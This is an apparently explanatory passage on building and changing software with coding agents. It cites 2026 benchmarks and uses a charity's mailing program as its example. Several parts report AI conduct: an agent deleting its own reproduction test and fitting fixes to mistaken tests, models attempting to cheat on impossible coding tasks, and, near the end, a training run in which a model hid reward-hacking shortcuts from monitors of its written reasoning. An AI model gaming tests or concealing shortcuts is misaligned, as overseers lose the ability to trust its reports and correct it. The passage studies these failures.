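All but the first of these can run automatically. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes a system that does this for web applications. Users review the acceptance tests, an agent runs them in a browser, and the coding agent receives a structured report of each failure so that it can repair the code.

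A new test should fail on the faulty code and pass on the fixed code, otherwise it may have nothing to do with the problem. This is not enough if an agent writes both the test and the fix. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 120 bugs that people had reported at Google and compared its work with the developers' fixes. Many of the agent's tests failed on the faulty code and passed after its own fix, but only about half of those also passed with the developer's fix. In some cases, the agent had fitted its fix to its own mistaken test. In others, it wrote a test and then deleted it as a temporary file. The agent used a model from 2025, so the numbers are probably better now. It is still sensible for the person who reported the problem to confirm the test's expected result, and for a reviewer to check that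 the test is still there at the end.

The check also needs the right scope. If the charity's staff report that a couple received two letters, an agent might add the rule "one letter per address", which would be wrong for a student hall. Three examples make the intended rule clearer:

| Donors on the list | Letters |
|---|---|
| A couple who share a house | 1 |
| Two students with separate rooms in the same hall | 2 |
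| One person who signed up twice | 1 |

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) automates something similar for corrections that users give to coding agents. The system works out where a correction applies and drafts a check. It then tries the check on examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it, and activates the check only if it handles all of them correctly. In a separate test with six models, agents followed 55.0% of users' earlier preferences when given them as written rules, and 70.1% when checks enforced the rules. The test covered only 29 preferences, but it suggests that adding a line to the agent's instructions is not enough.

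If the same sort of fault keeps coming back, changing the design may be better than adding another test. The grading program could store each edit under both the exam and the question, so that edits to one exam could not affect another. The engineer in Davis and colleagues' study repeatedly either changed the design to rule out a whole class of faults or added a check for all of them. The tests, analysis tools, documentation and other supporting material took a lot of upkeep and grew to 2.75 times the size of the program itself.

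Some findings are decisions or assumptions that no test can settle. Weber now records these with the reasoning and a condition for revisiting them. For the fault that let edits spread between exams, such a note might have recorded the assumption that question identifiers are unique, to be revisited once the program handles more than one exam.

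## Changing the requirements of an existing program

When a trial reveals a missing requirement, somebody has to change a program that people may already rely on. The couples who complained to the charity want one letter per household, but everyone else on the list still expects a letter of their own. The change has to satisfy the couples without affecting the letters that other donors receive.

### Programs that alter their surroundings

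Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs develop over many releases, argued in 1980 that such changes never stop. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of Lehman's paper of the same name, explains three kinds of program:

- An S-program solves a problem that a specification defines completely. The charity's function `shared` is one, once someone has settled what to do about repeats.
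- A P-program tackles a real problem that a specification can only approximate, such as forecasting the weather. If the results are poor, the program has to change even though the problem has not.
- An E-program automates a human activity and becomes part of the world it models. The charity's whole mailing system is an E-program.

Using an E-program can create new requirements. Suppose the charity sends a free calendar to everyone who gave in both of the last two years. Once donors learn the rule, some of them split a single gift between December and January to qualify. The charity now needs a different rule, and no interview could have revealed this beforehand, because donors had no reason to split gifts until doing so earned them a calendar.

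Lehman's law of continuing change holds that P-programs and E-programs become steadily less useful unless people keep changing them. His law of increasing complexity holds that each change makes a program's structure worse unless somebody works to prevent it. In one operating system he studied, releases that changed unusually many modules per day tended to cause serious trouble and need a lot of cleanup.

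In a comment on the summary, a reader objects that Lehman had too little data for anyone to take seriously today. That matters less for the first law, since a program clearly needs to change when the activity it serves changes. The second law is a claim about what happens to code, and researchers can now test it by having coding agents extend the same program many times.

### What a change has to preserve

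A regression is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. Regressions are easy to miss because people usually try the feature they asked for and not the ones they already had. Rerunning the old checks helps, but a new requirement can make some of those checks wrong. The household rule would affect the charity's checks like this:

| Existing check | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Each donor number gets exactly one letter | Replace it with one letter per household |
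| Each letter greets one donor by name | Revise it so that a couple's letter names both |
| Nobody who has opted out gets a letter | Keep it |

The last rule also interacts with the new one. If one partner has opted out, the household should still get a letter, but the letter should name only the other partner. Neither rule mentions this case, so the change needs a new test that combines them.

An agent that must pass every old test cannot change a requirement that those tests enforce. But if it may edit any test that fails, it can hide a regression. Before the agent starts, the person requesting the change should therefore decide which old tests the change replaces, and the rest should stay fixed.

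### Three ways to give an agent the same task

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents implement new requirements in existing software. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks from 34 open-source repositories, each with two to eight stages. In one task, the user of a drawing program first asks for a menu that offers connected shapes. The user later asks for the connecting arrows to follow shapes as they are dragged, and for blur effects that also appear in exported images. At every stage, tests cover the new requirement, all the earlier ones and the software's original behaviour.

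Twelve models attempted each task in three ways, all using Claude Code:

- Everything upfront: the agent receives the complete specification and works in a single session.
- Requests in stages: the agent receives one stage's requirements at a time, and nobody tells it about failures.
- Stages with corrections: a simulated user also reports failures in everyday terms, such as an arrow that stays in its old position. The agent gets at most two corrections per stage.

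A task counted as complete only if every requirement and all the original behaviour passed at the end.

| Tasks completed | Everything upfront | Requests in stages | Stages with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
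| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |

Working in stages also gives the agent more turns, so the comparison does not show that people should hold back requirements they already know. On a six-stage task, the agent has one session if it receives everything upfront, up to six responses if the requests come in stages, and up to 18 with corrections. The average run used 6.9 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) with everything upfront, 12.1 million in stages and 17.8 million with corrections. A fairer test would give the agent the full specification and then prompt it to continue as many times as in the staged version.

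Chance may also account for part of the gain from corrections, because the runs with and without them were separate. In 119 cases, a model completed a task in the version with corrections but failed it in the version without. In 57 of these, the successful run received no corrections. In another 28 cases, the model succeeded only in the version without corrections.

### Failed repairs and broken features

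When the latest request depended on information the agents had not had before, they implemented it at the first attempt 77.3% of the time. They were much less successful at fixing failures. Of 733 stages that failed at first and then received corrections, 113 (15.4%) passed within two corrections, 95 after the first and 18 after the second.

The 15.4% figure probably understates how well agents can make repairs. A stage passes only if all the earlier requirements work too, so one unfixed fault can make every later stage fail. Nine TypeScript tasks accounted for nearly half of the failed stages, and agents recovered only 4% of those, compared with 26% in the other tasks. Each report also described at most two problems, so an agent whose code had more faults had to find some of them itself.

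Still, in 19 of the 91 cases where an agent repaired the reported requirement, another requirement remained unmet. This is another reason to rerun every check after a repair.

Feng and colleagues also followed requirements that had passed once and had further checks at later stages. Of 642, 73 later failed, which is 11.4%. This is the chance that a requirement breaks at any point during the rest of the task, so the chance per change is lower. If three earlier requirements each had an independent 11.4% chance of breaking, the chance that all three survived would be

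(1 − 0.114)³ ≈ 0.70

or about 70%. With ten such requirements, it would be about 30%.

One mistake can break several features at once, so failures are not independent. While adding the second feature to a chat application, Grok 4.6 introduced an error that stopped the application from working properly and persisted while the agent added four more features. When failures cluster like this, more programs remain undamaged than the calculation suggests, but those that break have more broken features.

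The rate also varied a lot by model. Grok 4.6 broke 13 of 46 requirements, and GPT-6 Astra broke none of 57. GPT-6 Astra's result is excellent, although a model with a true failure rate of 5% would also break none of 57 about one time in twenty.

Unrepaired regressions were the main cause of only 13 of the 263 failed runs with corrections. Far more often, the agent had implemented the wrong behaviour, stopped the program from running, or written code that the program never used. In 75.3% of the failed runs, the agent had skipped a relevant check of what the user would do, or had tested something else instead. One agent confirmed that an internal routine for merging data worked, but the service that users reached still ran the old code. An agent should therefore test a change through the same command, screen or address that the user will use.

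### What the agent could have known earlier

If agents could foresee later requirements, people would have to make fewer changes. Feng and colleagues examined the 147 requirements that came after the first stage of a task. They judged that 85 of them (58%) depended on new information from the user or a discovery that the agent could not have made earlier. For 42, the earlier requests at least suggested the general direction. Only 16 of these were clear enough for an agent to implement early without much risk of guessing wrong.

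The agents' behaviour fits these labels. In the runs with corrections, they implemented the 16 clear requirements before anyone asked in 44 of 179 cases. For the 85 requirements that needed new information, they did so in one of 956 cases. Better models could probably raise the first figure a good deal, but the second depends mostly on what people have said so far.

The 58% is not an estimate for ordinary projects, because the researchers designed the benchmark's tasks by combining public feature requests into sequences, and some of the combined requests are only loosely related. In one task, the first request concerns the modules of a web server and the next is for a function that formats lengths of time, which nobody could have predicted from the first. Coding agents also made the initial judgements, and only one researcher reviewed them all.

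FeatureLoop's requirements only accumulate, so an agent never has to remove a feature or replace an old rule. The charity's household rule would test whether an agent can break one old behaviour on purpose while preserving the others.

### Code that becomes harder to change

A program can pass its tests after every change and still become harder to work on. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having agents write programs from scratch and repeatedly extend them. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps in total. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later steps add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic fixes. An agent that designs its first version to handle only Python has much more to rewrite later.

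At each step, the agent receives the new specification and its existing code, but not its earlier conversation or the tests. None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 29 of the 196 steps (14.8%). At another 26 steps, it passed all the tests for the new features but failed at least one older test. Some of those older tests may never have passed, so these failures may not all be regressions.

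Orlanski and colleagues used two measures of code quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with each branch. Each function then has a weight:

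weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with complexity 2 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones weigh 2 × √25 = 10 each, or 100 together. Erosion is then 200 ÷ 300, or about 0.67.

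Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one problem, a function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, although one shared helper function could have handled all seven.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories that people maintain. They also tried a prompt that lists bad habits for the agent to avoid:

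| Average | All agents | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with the extra prompt | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The agents' code was about twice as eroded as the human code and 2.3 times as verbose. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human repositories, but by less at each step than in the agents' code. The rates are hard to compare because a step in the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a commit to an established project may change only a few lines.

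The ordinary prompt told agents that solving the specification was "all you need to do", so they had no instruction to keep the code tidy. With the extra prompt, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the human average. However, the prompt mostly improved the code from the start and did little to stop it getting worse with each step. GPT-5.5 passed 9.2% of steps with the extra prompt, fewer than without it, while GPT-5.3 Codex passed as many as before.

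These results fit Lehman's second law, since nobody did the work of keeping the structure simple. Whether the decline matters to users is less clear. Erosion was almost uncorrelated with whether the next step passed its tests (−0.02) and only weakly correlated with that step's cost (0.17). The number of lines correlated more strongly with cost (0.50). The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may write better code. For now, it makes sense to ask an agent to simplify the code as a separate job after every few changes, with all the checks in place, instead of relying on a prompt alone.

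### Patching the code or regenerating it

All these experiments had agents patch an existing program. The alternative is to change the specification and have an agent write the program again, as some advocates of spec-driven development propose. Jones (2026), in *Specification based programming*, suggests a cycle for doing this:

1. A developer and a language model extend the program from the current specification.
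2. The model uses the record of their conversation to update the specification so that it describes the code they ended up with.
3. The model generates all the software again from the new specification. The developer runs the existing tests and compares several independently generated versions.
4. If the program needs more features, the cycle starts again.

The second step addresses the problem that people discover much of what they want while coding and may never write it down. In a comment on the post, a developer reports that their team generates specifications once, adjusts them by hand and then rarely changes them. Regenerating a program from one of those specifications would lose whatever the team had since added to the code.

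Regenerating the code removes the clutter that patches leave behind. But Jones expects specifications to become large, complicated and badly organised, just as source code does. Some of the clutter would then move into the specification, which people have to read.

The greater risk is that the new program differs from the old one in ways the specification does not mention. Suppose users rely on 200 details of a program's behaviour and the specification settles 180 of them. If a new version happens to make the same choice as the old one for 80% of the other 20, then

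20 × 0.2 = 4

details change, and every test based on the specification still passes. These details might include the wording of an error message that another program looks for, the way amounts are rounded, or a fix for an old bug that exists only in the code. A patch leaves most of these details alone because it leaves most of the code alone.

The next regeneration could change four other details, even from the same specification. Another commenter on the post points out that language models choose their output partly at random, so developers cannot count on getting an equivalent program again. The commenter therefore recommends keeping the generated source code. Jones also sees a benefit in publishing the source of at least one version, "as a kind of checksum". Jones reports no measurements comparing regeneration with patching.

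### Recovering a missing specification

Many existing programs have no specification that could be used to regenerate them. *SpecFirst* describes a way to recover one from a program that agents can run but whose source code they cannot read. One agent reads the documentation and runs the program on many inputs, testing extreme values, triggering errors, combining options and comparing the outputs of similar inputs. It then writes down what it found under six headings, including error patterns and edge cases. A second agent uses this document to write a new program.

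The researchers tested the method on 200 command-line programs, using hidden tests that compared each new program with the original. With GPT-5.5, the new programs passed 65.1% of the tests on average, compared with 59.0% when a single agent explored and coded in one go. The share of programs that passed at least 90% of their tests rose from 5.5% to 16.5%, and the average cost per program rose from $2.54 to $5.85. The researchers argue that a larger budget would not have helped the single agent, because it always stopped long before its limit. Telling it to keep exploring might still have helped.

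Without the separate document, the single agent could leave out a feature it had already seen. One of the programs, gomplate, fills in text templates using a large library of functions. The agent listed all the groups of functions early on but never mentioned six of them again and left them out of its program, which caused 126 tests to fail. Users' templates that relied on any of those groups would no longer have worked.

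Even with the separate exploration, the two agents' trials using GPT-5.5 together ran only 60.3% of the original program's lines, so the agents never saw what the rest of the code did. Of the 50 failures the researchers labelled by hand, 18 came from vague or incomplete specifications.

A team that owns its program can do better by also letting the agent read the source code, tests and old bug reports. But a recovered specification describes what the program does, including its mistakes. If the charity's system has always sent two letters to couples, an agent will record that as intended behaviour. Someone who knows the charity's work has to read the specification and mark what should change.

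### Choosing between them

Patching is safer for a small change to a program with many users and a sparse specification. Regenerating the code becomes reasonable when the specification and tests cover nearly everything people depend on, as Bun's tests largely did.

A team can regenerate some parts of a program and patch others. Lehman held that developers can always keep dividing a large program until a specification can fully define each part. The charity could regenerate `shared`, whose behaviour takes only a few lines to describe, and patch the code that handles addresses, opt-outs and years of special cases. This works only if the specification of `shared` also covers what the other parts rely on, such as the order of its results.

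Before replacing the old version, the charity can run both versions on last year's donor list and compare the letters one by one. Suppose the old program produces 5,000 letters and the new one produces 4,810, and the only intended change is the household rule. If 180 couples now get one letter instead of two, that explains 180 of the 190 missing letters, leaving ten for the staff to investigate. They should also check letters whose text has changed, which comparing totals would not reveal.

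This comparison covers only the situations in last year's list. If nobody on that list lived abroad, it would not test a rule for donors who do. The charity should therefore keep the old version ready to use until the new one has handled at least one real mailing.

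## Deciding which steps an AI system can take over

The charity could now leave most of the work on its mailing program to coding agents. Before handing over a step, it should ask who would notice a mistake, how soon, and whether anyone could still put it right. The answers differ a lot from one step of the loop to the next:

| Step | What AI systems now do | What still needs a person | Evidence |
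|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | Draft it from a few sentences and point out gaps | Saying what they want and reading the draft | Spec Kit's agent drafts every file, and a developer can move on without reading any |
| Turning it into checks | Write tests, formal specifications and proofs | Confirming that sample outputs are right | The best agent in TestSuiteBench caught 55.5% of the planted faults |
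| Settling ambiguity | Find an input on which two readings differ | Answering the question | In most of AM-Bench's setups, agents asked in about a tenth of the runs with unclear instructions |
| Writing and correcting code | Nearly all of it | Settling disputes that no document settles | Abenhaïm's agent changed 189 files and nobody reviewed the code |
| Finding faults the checks miss | Review code and try combinations of features | Writing hidden tests from knowledge of the work | SpecBench's agents did much worse on hidden tests than on visible ones |
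| Trying the program | Explore it in a browser and report bugs | Using it for real work | Several hundred tests missed the St. Gallen fault that spread edits between exams |
| Changing the requirements | Make the change and rerun the old checks | Noticing the need and deciding what may break | In FeatureLoop, 58% of later requirements depended on something the agent could not have known earlier |

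Some entries in the third column are there because agents are not yet good enough. Better models will probably write better tests and ask more of the right questions, which would leave people less of that work. Others are there because the information is not in any file. If only the user can say whether a behaviour is right, as Lahiri holds, a better model still has to ask the user or guess.

### From reading code to improving the agent's context

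*Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) distinguishes two loops. In the "why loop", people turn an idea into working software and revise the idea. The "how loop" produces the specifications, code and tests needed to do that. Morris expects people to keep running the why loop because they are the ones who want the result, so the dispute is about their place in the how loop.

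Suppose the program greets only one partner in its letters to couples. A person *in* the loop corrects the template or tells the agent what to change. A person *outside* the loop reports that the letter is wrong and waits for another version. A person *on* the loop changes the agent's harness so that the agent stops producing such letters. By "harness", Morris means the specifications, checks and guidance that control the agent's work.

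Morris favours working on the loop because people who inspect every line become a bottleneck, while people who stay out of the how loop may end up with messy code that slows the agents down. It is plausible that messy code slows agents down, but there is little evidence for it so far. In SlopCodeBench, the measure of structural decay correlated only weakly with the cost of the next change.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, describes a similar move as a series of steps. At the third step, a team that finds a fault asks what context the model was missing and how to supply it next time, rather than whether anyone read the code. People then spend their time on specifications and context, while Claude checks its own work from end to end. Cherny places Anthropic as a whole at step three and moving towards step four, which Cherny had personally just reached. The scheme relies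 on automated review and sandboxes that limit what an agent can damage, and Cherny warns teams to build trust in these checking loops before they advance.

Cherny told Fortune (2026) in February that engineers still have to understand the underlying principles, but that "in a year or two, it's not going to matter". By June, according to Fortune (2026), Claude was reviewing the code at Anthropic and a human still approved it. In October, InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code and that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The team also says it still lacks a control.

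Morris and Cherny disagree about how much to tell the agent. Morris wants teams to keep improving the harness, and eventually to let agents recommend improvements, score them for risk and benefit, and apply the safest ones without asking. Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny* (2026), a Chinese account of a talk, reports that Cherny advised developers to delete their custom configuration every six months and restore only the constraints that the model repeatedly fails without. Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for Opus 5, and in some trials the model did better without them.

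The two pieces of advice are compatible if one separates instructions from checks. A stronger model may not need instructions on how to work, such as "Plan before you edit," but however much it improves, it will still need the charity's requirements, such as "Nobody who has opted out gets a letter." Cherny's own recipe for a good task keeps this second kind of content. It consists of a goal, the constraints, a standard for completion, and a way for the model to verify its work, such as tests or screenshots.

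Claude Code is a favourable case for this way of working. Its developers use it every day, so they meet many of its faults within hours. In the talk *Engineering at AI Speed*, Wolff, a member of the team, stresses how much the team depends on using its own product and quickly withdrawing features that turn out badly. The charity sends its big mailing once a year, so it would get one round of feedback in the time Anthropic's team gets hundreds, and it cannot withdraw a letter once it is sent.

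Asking what context was missing also assumes that somebody could have supplied it. If the agent ignored opt-outs because it had never opened the folder containing the list, somebody could have pointed it there. But nobody at the charity had thought of the household rule, so nobody could have told the agent about it.

### Whether somebody still has to understand the code

Critics of this approach argue that a team cannot safely judge generated code by its results alone. They start from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) take from the AI researcher Jan Leike in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. A task is crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts agree on the right answer, and fuzzy if it lacks such criteria and reasonable experts may differ. Bowkis and colleagues count writing the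 code for an experiment as crisp.

The critics think this is a mistake. Code for a programming contest is crisp because the contest has a checker, which an experiment usually lacks. An experiment's written plan also leaves out many details, such as how to treat missing data, whether one category is so common that a program can score well by always choosing it, and how much rounding error is tolerable. A programmer settles these points while writing the code, and each choice can change the result. Bowkis and colleagues partly concede this, saying that tasks which appear crisp contain many judgement calls about details.

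Consider an experiment in which a strong AI model learns from labels that a weaker model has produced. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measure

performance gap recovered = (trained score − weak score) ÷ (best possible score − weak score)

Suppose a weak model scores 60%, the strong model could reach 80% with perfect labels, and a new training method raises the strong model's true score to 66%. The method has recovered 6 of the 20 points, or 30% of the gap. If a bug in the scoring code adds 6 points to the trained model's score, the published figure becomes 12 of 20, or 60% of the gap. The project's tests still pass because they check that data flows from one stage to the next, not that the scoring is fair. If the bug had subtracted 6 points, the method would have appeared to recover none of the gap.

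Researchers are likely to treat these two bugs differently. Someone who hoped the method would work has much more reason to investigate a score of zero than a score of 60%. If ten experiments have a flattering bug and ten have a damaging one, and researchers find the bug behind eight of the ten disappointing results but only two of the ten welcome ones, then eight flattering errors survive and only two damaging ones. The bias can work the other way for an unfashionable idea, because researchers expect it to fail and may not look for a bug when it does, so a sound idea can be abandoned.

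Safety researchers often hope to find that a method makes an AI system safer, so the errors they miss tend to make systems look safer than they are. Ordinary software development has the same bias, but users complain when the software fails.

The obvious reply is that automatic checks are improving fast. A proof checker such as Lean can already verify a mathematical result, and nobody has to understand how the AI found the proof. Agents are also cheating less on some tests. Bowkis and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks, and Anthropic has reported 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview on tasks of this kind. If this continues, reading code may come to seem as unnecessary as reading a compiler's output.

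The critics answer that most AI research consists of experiments, which nobody knows how to state fully in logic. As agents improve, people also give them longer and harder tasks, where METR found more cheating, so the rate of cheating could fall on a fixed test but stay constant in daily work. The critics say that anyone who wants to stop reading the code must first show that a check reliably detects code that departs from its specification. They do not accept documentation as a substitute if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the documentation, since it may describe what the agent meant to do rather than what the code does.

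The critics are more convincing about the danger than about their remedy, which is to have experts read the code. Human reviewers miss bugs too, and the critics haven't measured how many faults experts would find that current tools miss. Nobody can read all the code that agents now produce, so the critics would concentrate on the most important parts. For the charity, those might be the fifty lines that decide who gets a letter, and the layout code would go unread.

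A team can meet this burden of proof by planting faults in its own program, as TestSuiteBench did, and counting how many the automatic review finds and how many a human expert finds. If the review catches 19 of 20 planted faults in the scoring code and the expert catches 12, insisting on the expert would be hard to defend. As with Lahiri's mutations, the planted faults would have to resemble real ones.

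### Requirements that come from other programs

Chlipala, who wants machine-checked specifications to replace English prompts, expects people to do less of the work in the loop for a different reason. *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy* argues that finding out what users want has always taken most of the effort in software engineering, but becomes much easier when the users are other programs.

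Besides not knowing exactly what they want, people often do not know what is feasible or what it would cost. Chlipala adds that evolution put little pressure on human minds to be easy to read, and that people sometimes benefit from hiding what would impress them. A program, by contrast, must at least be clear enough for a computer to run.

The essay's example is a function `power(x, n)`, which raises x to the power n. An AI agent that uses it constantly notices that in half of the cases n is 13. It therefore produces a special version, `power13`, which skips all the tests on n and needs five multiplications. The requirement for the new function is exact, and nobody had to be interviewed to get it:

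power13(x) = power(x, 13) for every x

Chlipala expects much of the economy to consist of clusters of AI agents that deal mainly with one another, while a few gatekeepers deal with people. Inside a cluster, agents would derive most requirements from their own specifications. A team building a web browser can already do a modest version of this by taking many of its requirements from published internet standards.

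For the charity, this would cover the file that its program sends to the printing firm's program. The printer's software needs certain fields in a certain order, and an agent can learn that from the software without a meeting. It would not cover the household rule. Chlipala accepts that requirements which come from people will stay at least as hard as they are now, and that somebody must also write a specification for the whole cluster. His claim is that most projects, by number, would be internal to the cluster.

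Copying a specification also copies its errors. Suppose the braking software of the aircraft at Warsaw had sent an agent a request for a faster routine to read the wheel sensors. The agent could have derived the requirement correctly and proved that its routine met it, and the wheels would still have skidded. The false assumption was about runways, and nobody has an occasion to question it when one program sends a request to another. Large collections of requirements also tend to contain contradictions. One reader of the essay, with experience of very large corporate projects, describes databases of thousands of requirements that never became fully consistent, whatever method the company used. The reader would like AI to flag the gaps and conflicts, which looks like a more immediate use for it.

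The goals of many of today's AI agents are also hard to read. Chlipala would prefer other methods because learned systems have little visible structure, which makes it hard to work out what they "want". If the clusters consist of language models anyway, much of the promised clarity is lost.

### A model in place of the user

If people are slow to answer and hard to interview, an agent might consult a model of the person instead. The simulated users in SWE-Clar and FeatureLoop had the requirements in advance, so those benchmarks don't show whether a model could work out the requirements for itself.

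A model can probably infer a lot from past choices. The charity's old letters show how formal it likes to be, and its corrections show that staff want surnames in capitals on the envelope. Its emails may show that it always apologises by post and never by phone. A model that has read all this could answer many of an agent's questions immediately, at any hour.

The charity could test such a model much as it tests a program, by giving it the decisions that staff made up to June and having it predict those from July to December. If the model got 90% right, that would be decent evidence that it can predict similar decisions, but no evidence about decisions that staff have never had to make, because the records contain none of those.

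Some of these missing decisions concern preferences that exist but have left no trace. The director may feel strongly that nobody should get an appeal in the month after a bereavement, but never have had to say so. The director could state this preference at once if asked, but a model could only guess it.

In other cases the person has not formed a preference yet. Before the St. Gallen meetings, nobody had a view about what feedback students would find readable. A model trained on many universities might have predicted that checkboxes would be unpopular, and such predictions are useful. But a person's eventual preference may depend on which version they see first, who complains, and what a change turns out to require. Until then, there may be no preference for the model to predict. In FeatureLoop, agents almost never anticipated needs that depended on new information.

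Like a specification recovered from an old program, a model of past behaviour also preserves past mistakes, such as sending couples two letters.

Using the same AI model to write the code and simulate the user adds a further risk. Suppose a request has two readings and a model takes the wrong one 20% of the time. If the coder and the simulated user err independently, they agree on the wrong reading in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. That share can rise to 20% if they are the same model and make the same mistakes, and asking the simulated user then gives the agent no new information.

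For these reasons, a model of the user seems better suited to sorting questions than to answering all of them. Suppose an agent has twenty open choices, and the model is confident about fifteen. The staff answer the other five. If the model is right about fourteen of the fifteen, one wrong guess remains, which matters little if it is about a typeface. Questions about opt-outs should go to a person however confident the model is, because a wrong answer would break a promise to a donor. The agent should also list the answers that came from the model, so that staff do not mistake them for their own decisions.

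### How much faster the whole loop can go

Even perfect automation of one step has a limited effect on the whole. If coding takes a share f of the total effort and becomes s times faster, and nothing else changes, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, from the study of programs that can only partly run in parallel. Suppose coding is 40% of the effort. If it becomes free, the other 60% remains, and 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67. The last two rows below show what happens if the rest of the work changes as well:

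| Coding, 40% of the effort | Other work, 60% of the effort | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | Unchanged | 1.25 |
| Ten times as fast | Unchanged | 1.56 |
| Free | Unchanged | 1.67 |
| Free | Grows to 70, because there is more to review | 1.43 |
| Free | Shrinks to 40, because agents also do some of the testing | 2.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first increases in coding speed. Making coding instant rather than ten times as fast raises the overall speedup only from 1.56 to 1.67, so a team that already has a good coding agent would gain more from speeding up something else. If reviewing grew by 40 points, it would cancel the gain altogether. In the go-karting trial of Spec Kit, the extra reviewing more than cancelled the gain.

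Cherny describes Anthropic's experience as a series of such shifts. After Claude took over code review, maintainability and security became the next obstacles, and the company automated part of that work too. Its advice, Cherny told Fortune, is "Find the bottleneck, solve the bottleneck". Huxiu reports that Anthropic runs 20 to 30 daily routines that remove dead code, add tests and merge duplicated parts. Cherny considers coding close to solved for most development work, and expects builders to differ in how well they ask questions, design products, understand users and judge what is commercially worthwhile, skills which belong mostly to the 60%.

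Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the AI model of that name, is consistent with the arithmetic. It finds that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated, with humans still involved, but that the whole process has not sped up significantly. This is one company's assessment of its own work, and the results could differ elsewhere.

The limit of 1.67 holds only while people keep working in the same way. Once a version takes almost no effort to produce, a team may build three and compare them instead of meeting to decide which to build, which also shrinks the 60% of the work that isn't coding. The 40% for coding is also an assumption. On a port like Bun's, where the old program and its tests already settle nearly everything, coding is most of the work, so the possible gain is far larger.

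Waiting time follows the same formula. If each round takes one day of coding and two days for staff to try the result, eliminating the coding time shortens a round from three days to two. The charity could then finish its ten rounds in 20 days instead of 30, or use the full 30 days for 15 rounds, which gives people five more chances to notice something they had not thought of. Wolff argues that once coding costs nothing, the speed of learning is the only advantage left. On that view, the extra rounds are worth more than finishing early, provided somebody uses each version for real work.

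### When failures stay hidden

Iterative refinement assumes that a team can try a version, see what is wrong with it and try again. Some people who work on AI safety doubt that this will hold for advanced AI systems, because the process can fail even when a team repeats it many times.

They argue that engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and repeat. Where this works for AI, they say, companies will do it anyway, because customers complain and the fixes pay for themselves. On this view, disasters will come mainly from the cases where it does not work, so safety researchers should concentrate on those.

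Iterative refinement can fail when a correction hides a problem instead of solving it. If a manager rewards developers for reducing the number of errors on a dashboard, some will fix bugs, but others will make the program fail silently. Over time, the dashboard improves while the customers' experience gets worse. Proponents of this argument think that training an AI system on human approval has the same effect, because it removes the faults that people notice and favours those they overlook.

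A loop can also fail because nobody knows what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm became clear only after decades of use on a huge scale. No laboratory trial would have exposed it. An AI system could in principle point out such dangers, but a person who lacks the knowledge to check its warning cannot tell whether it is true, and has to trust the system whose reliability is in doubt.

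The main objection is that this argument treats the loop as either working or failing, when it can also partly work. Training on human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, and on balance it may make the loop work better. If success depends on passing a threshold, even a small improvement could be enough. Proponents reply that such intermediate cases are rare. They say the loop that companies run for commercial reasons will nearly always either be enough or fall so far short that extra feedback training would not make it succeed.

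The objection seems logically right. The possibility that the loop will fail does not imply that improving it is pointless, and the argument gives no evidence for its claim that intermediate cases are rare. But the objection also depends on feedback fixing more than it hides in the cases that matter. A third participant in the debate makes a point that holds whichever side is right. Repeated attempts may eventually lead to a solution, but if one of the failures is irreversible, the solution has to come before that failure.

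### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs that the model is taking a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in the test. Google measured a small case of a model hiding these signs, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, the penalty for shortcuts also acted on the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage from Google's report.

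Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To see what this means, suppose that the typical features track the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start there would be 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones would rise from about 11 to

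126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

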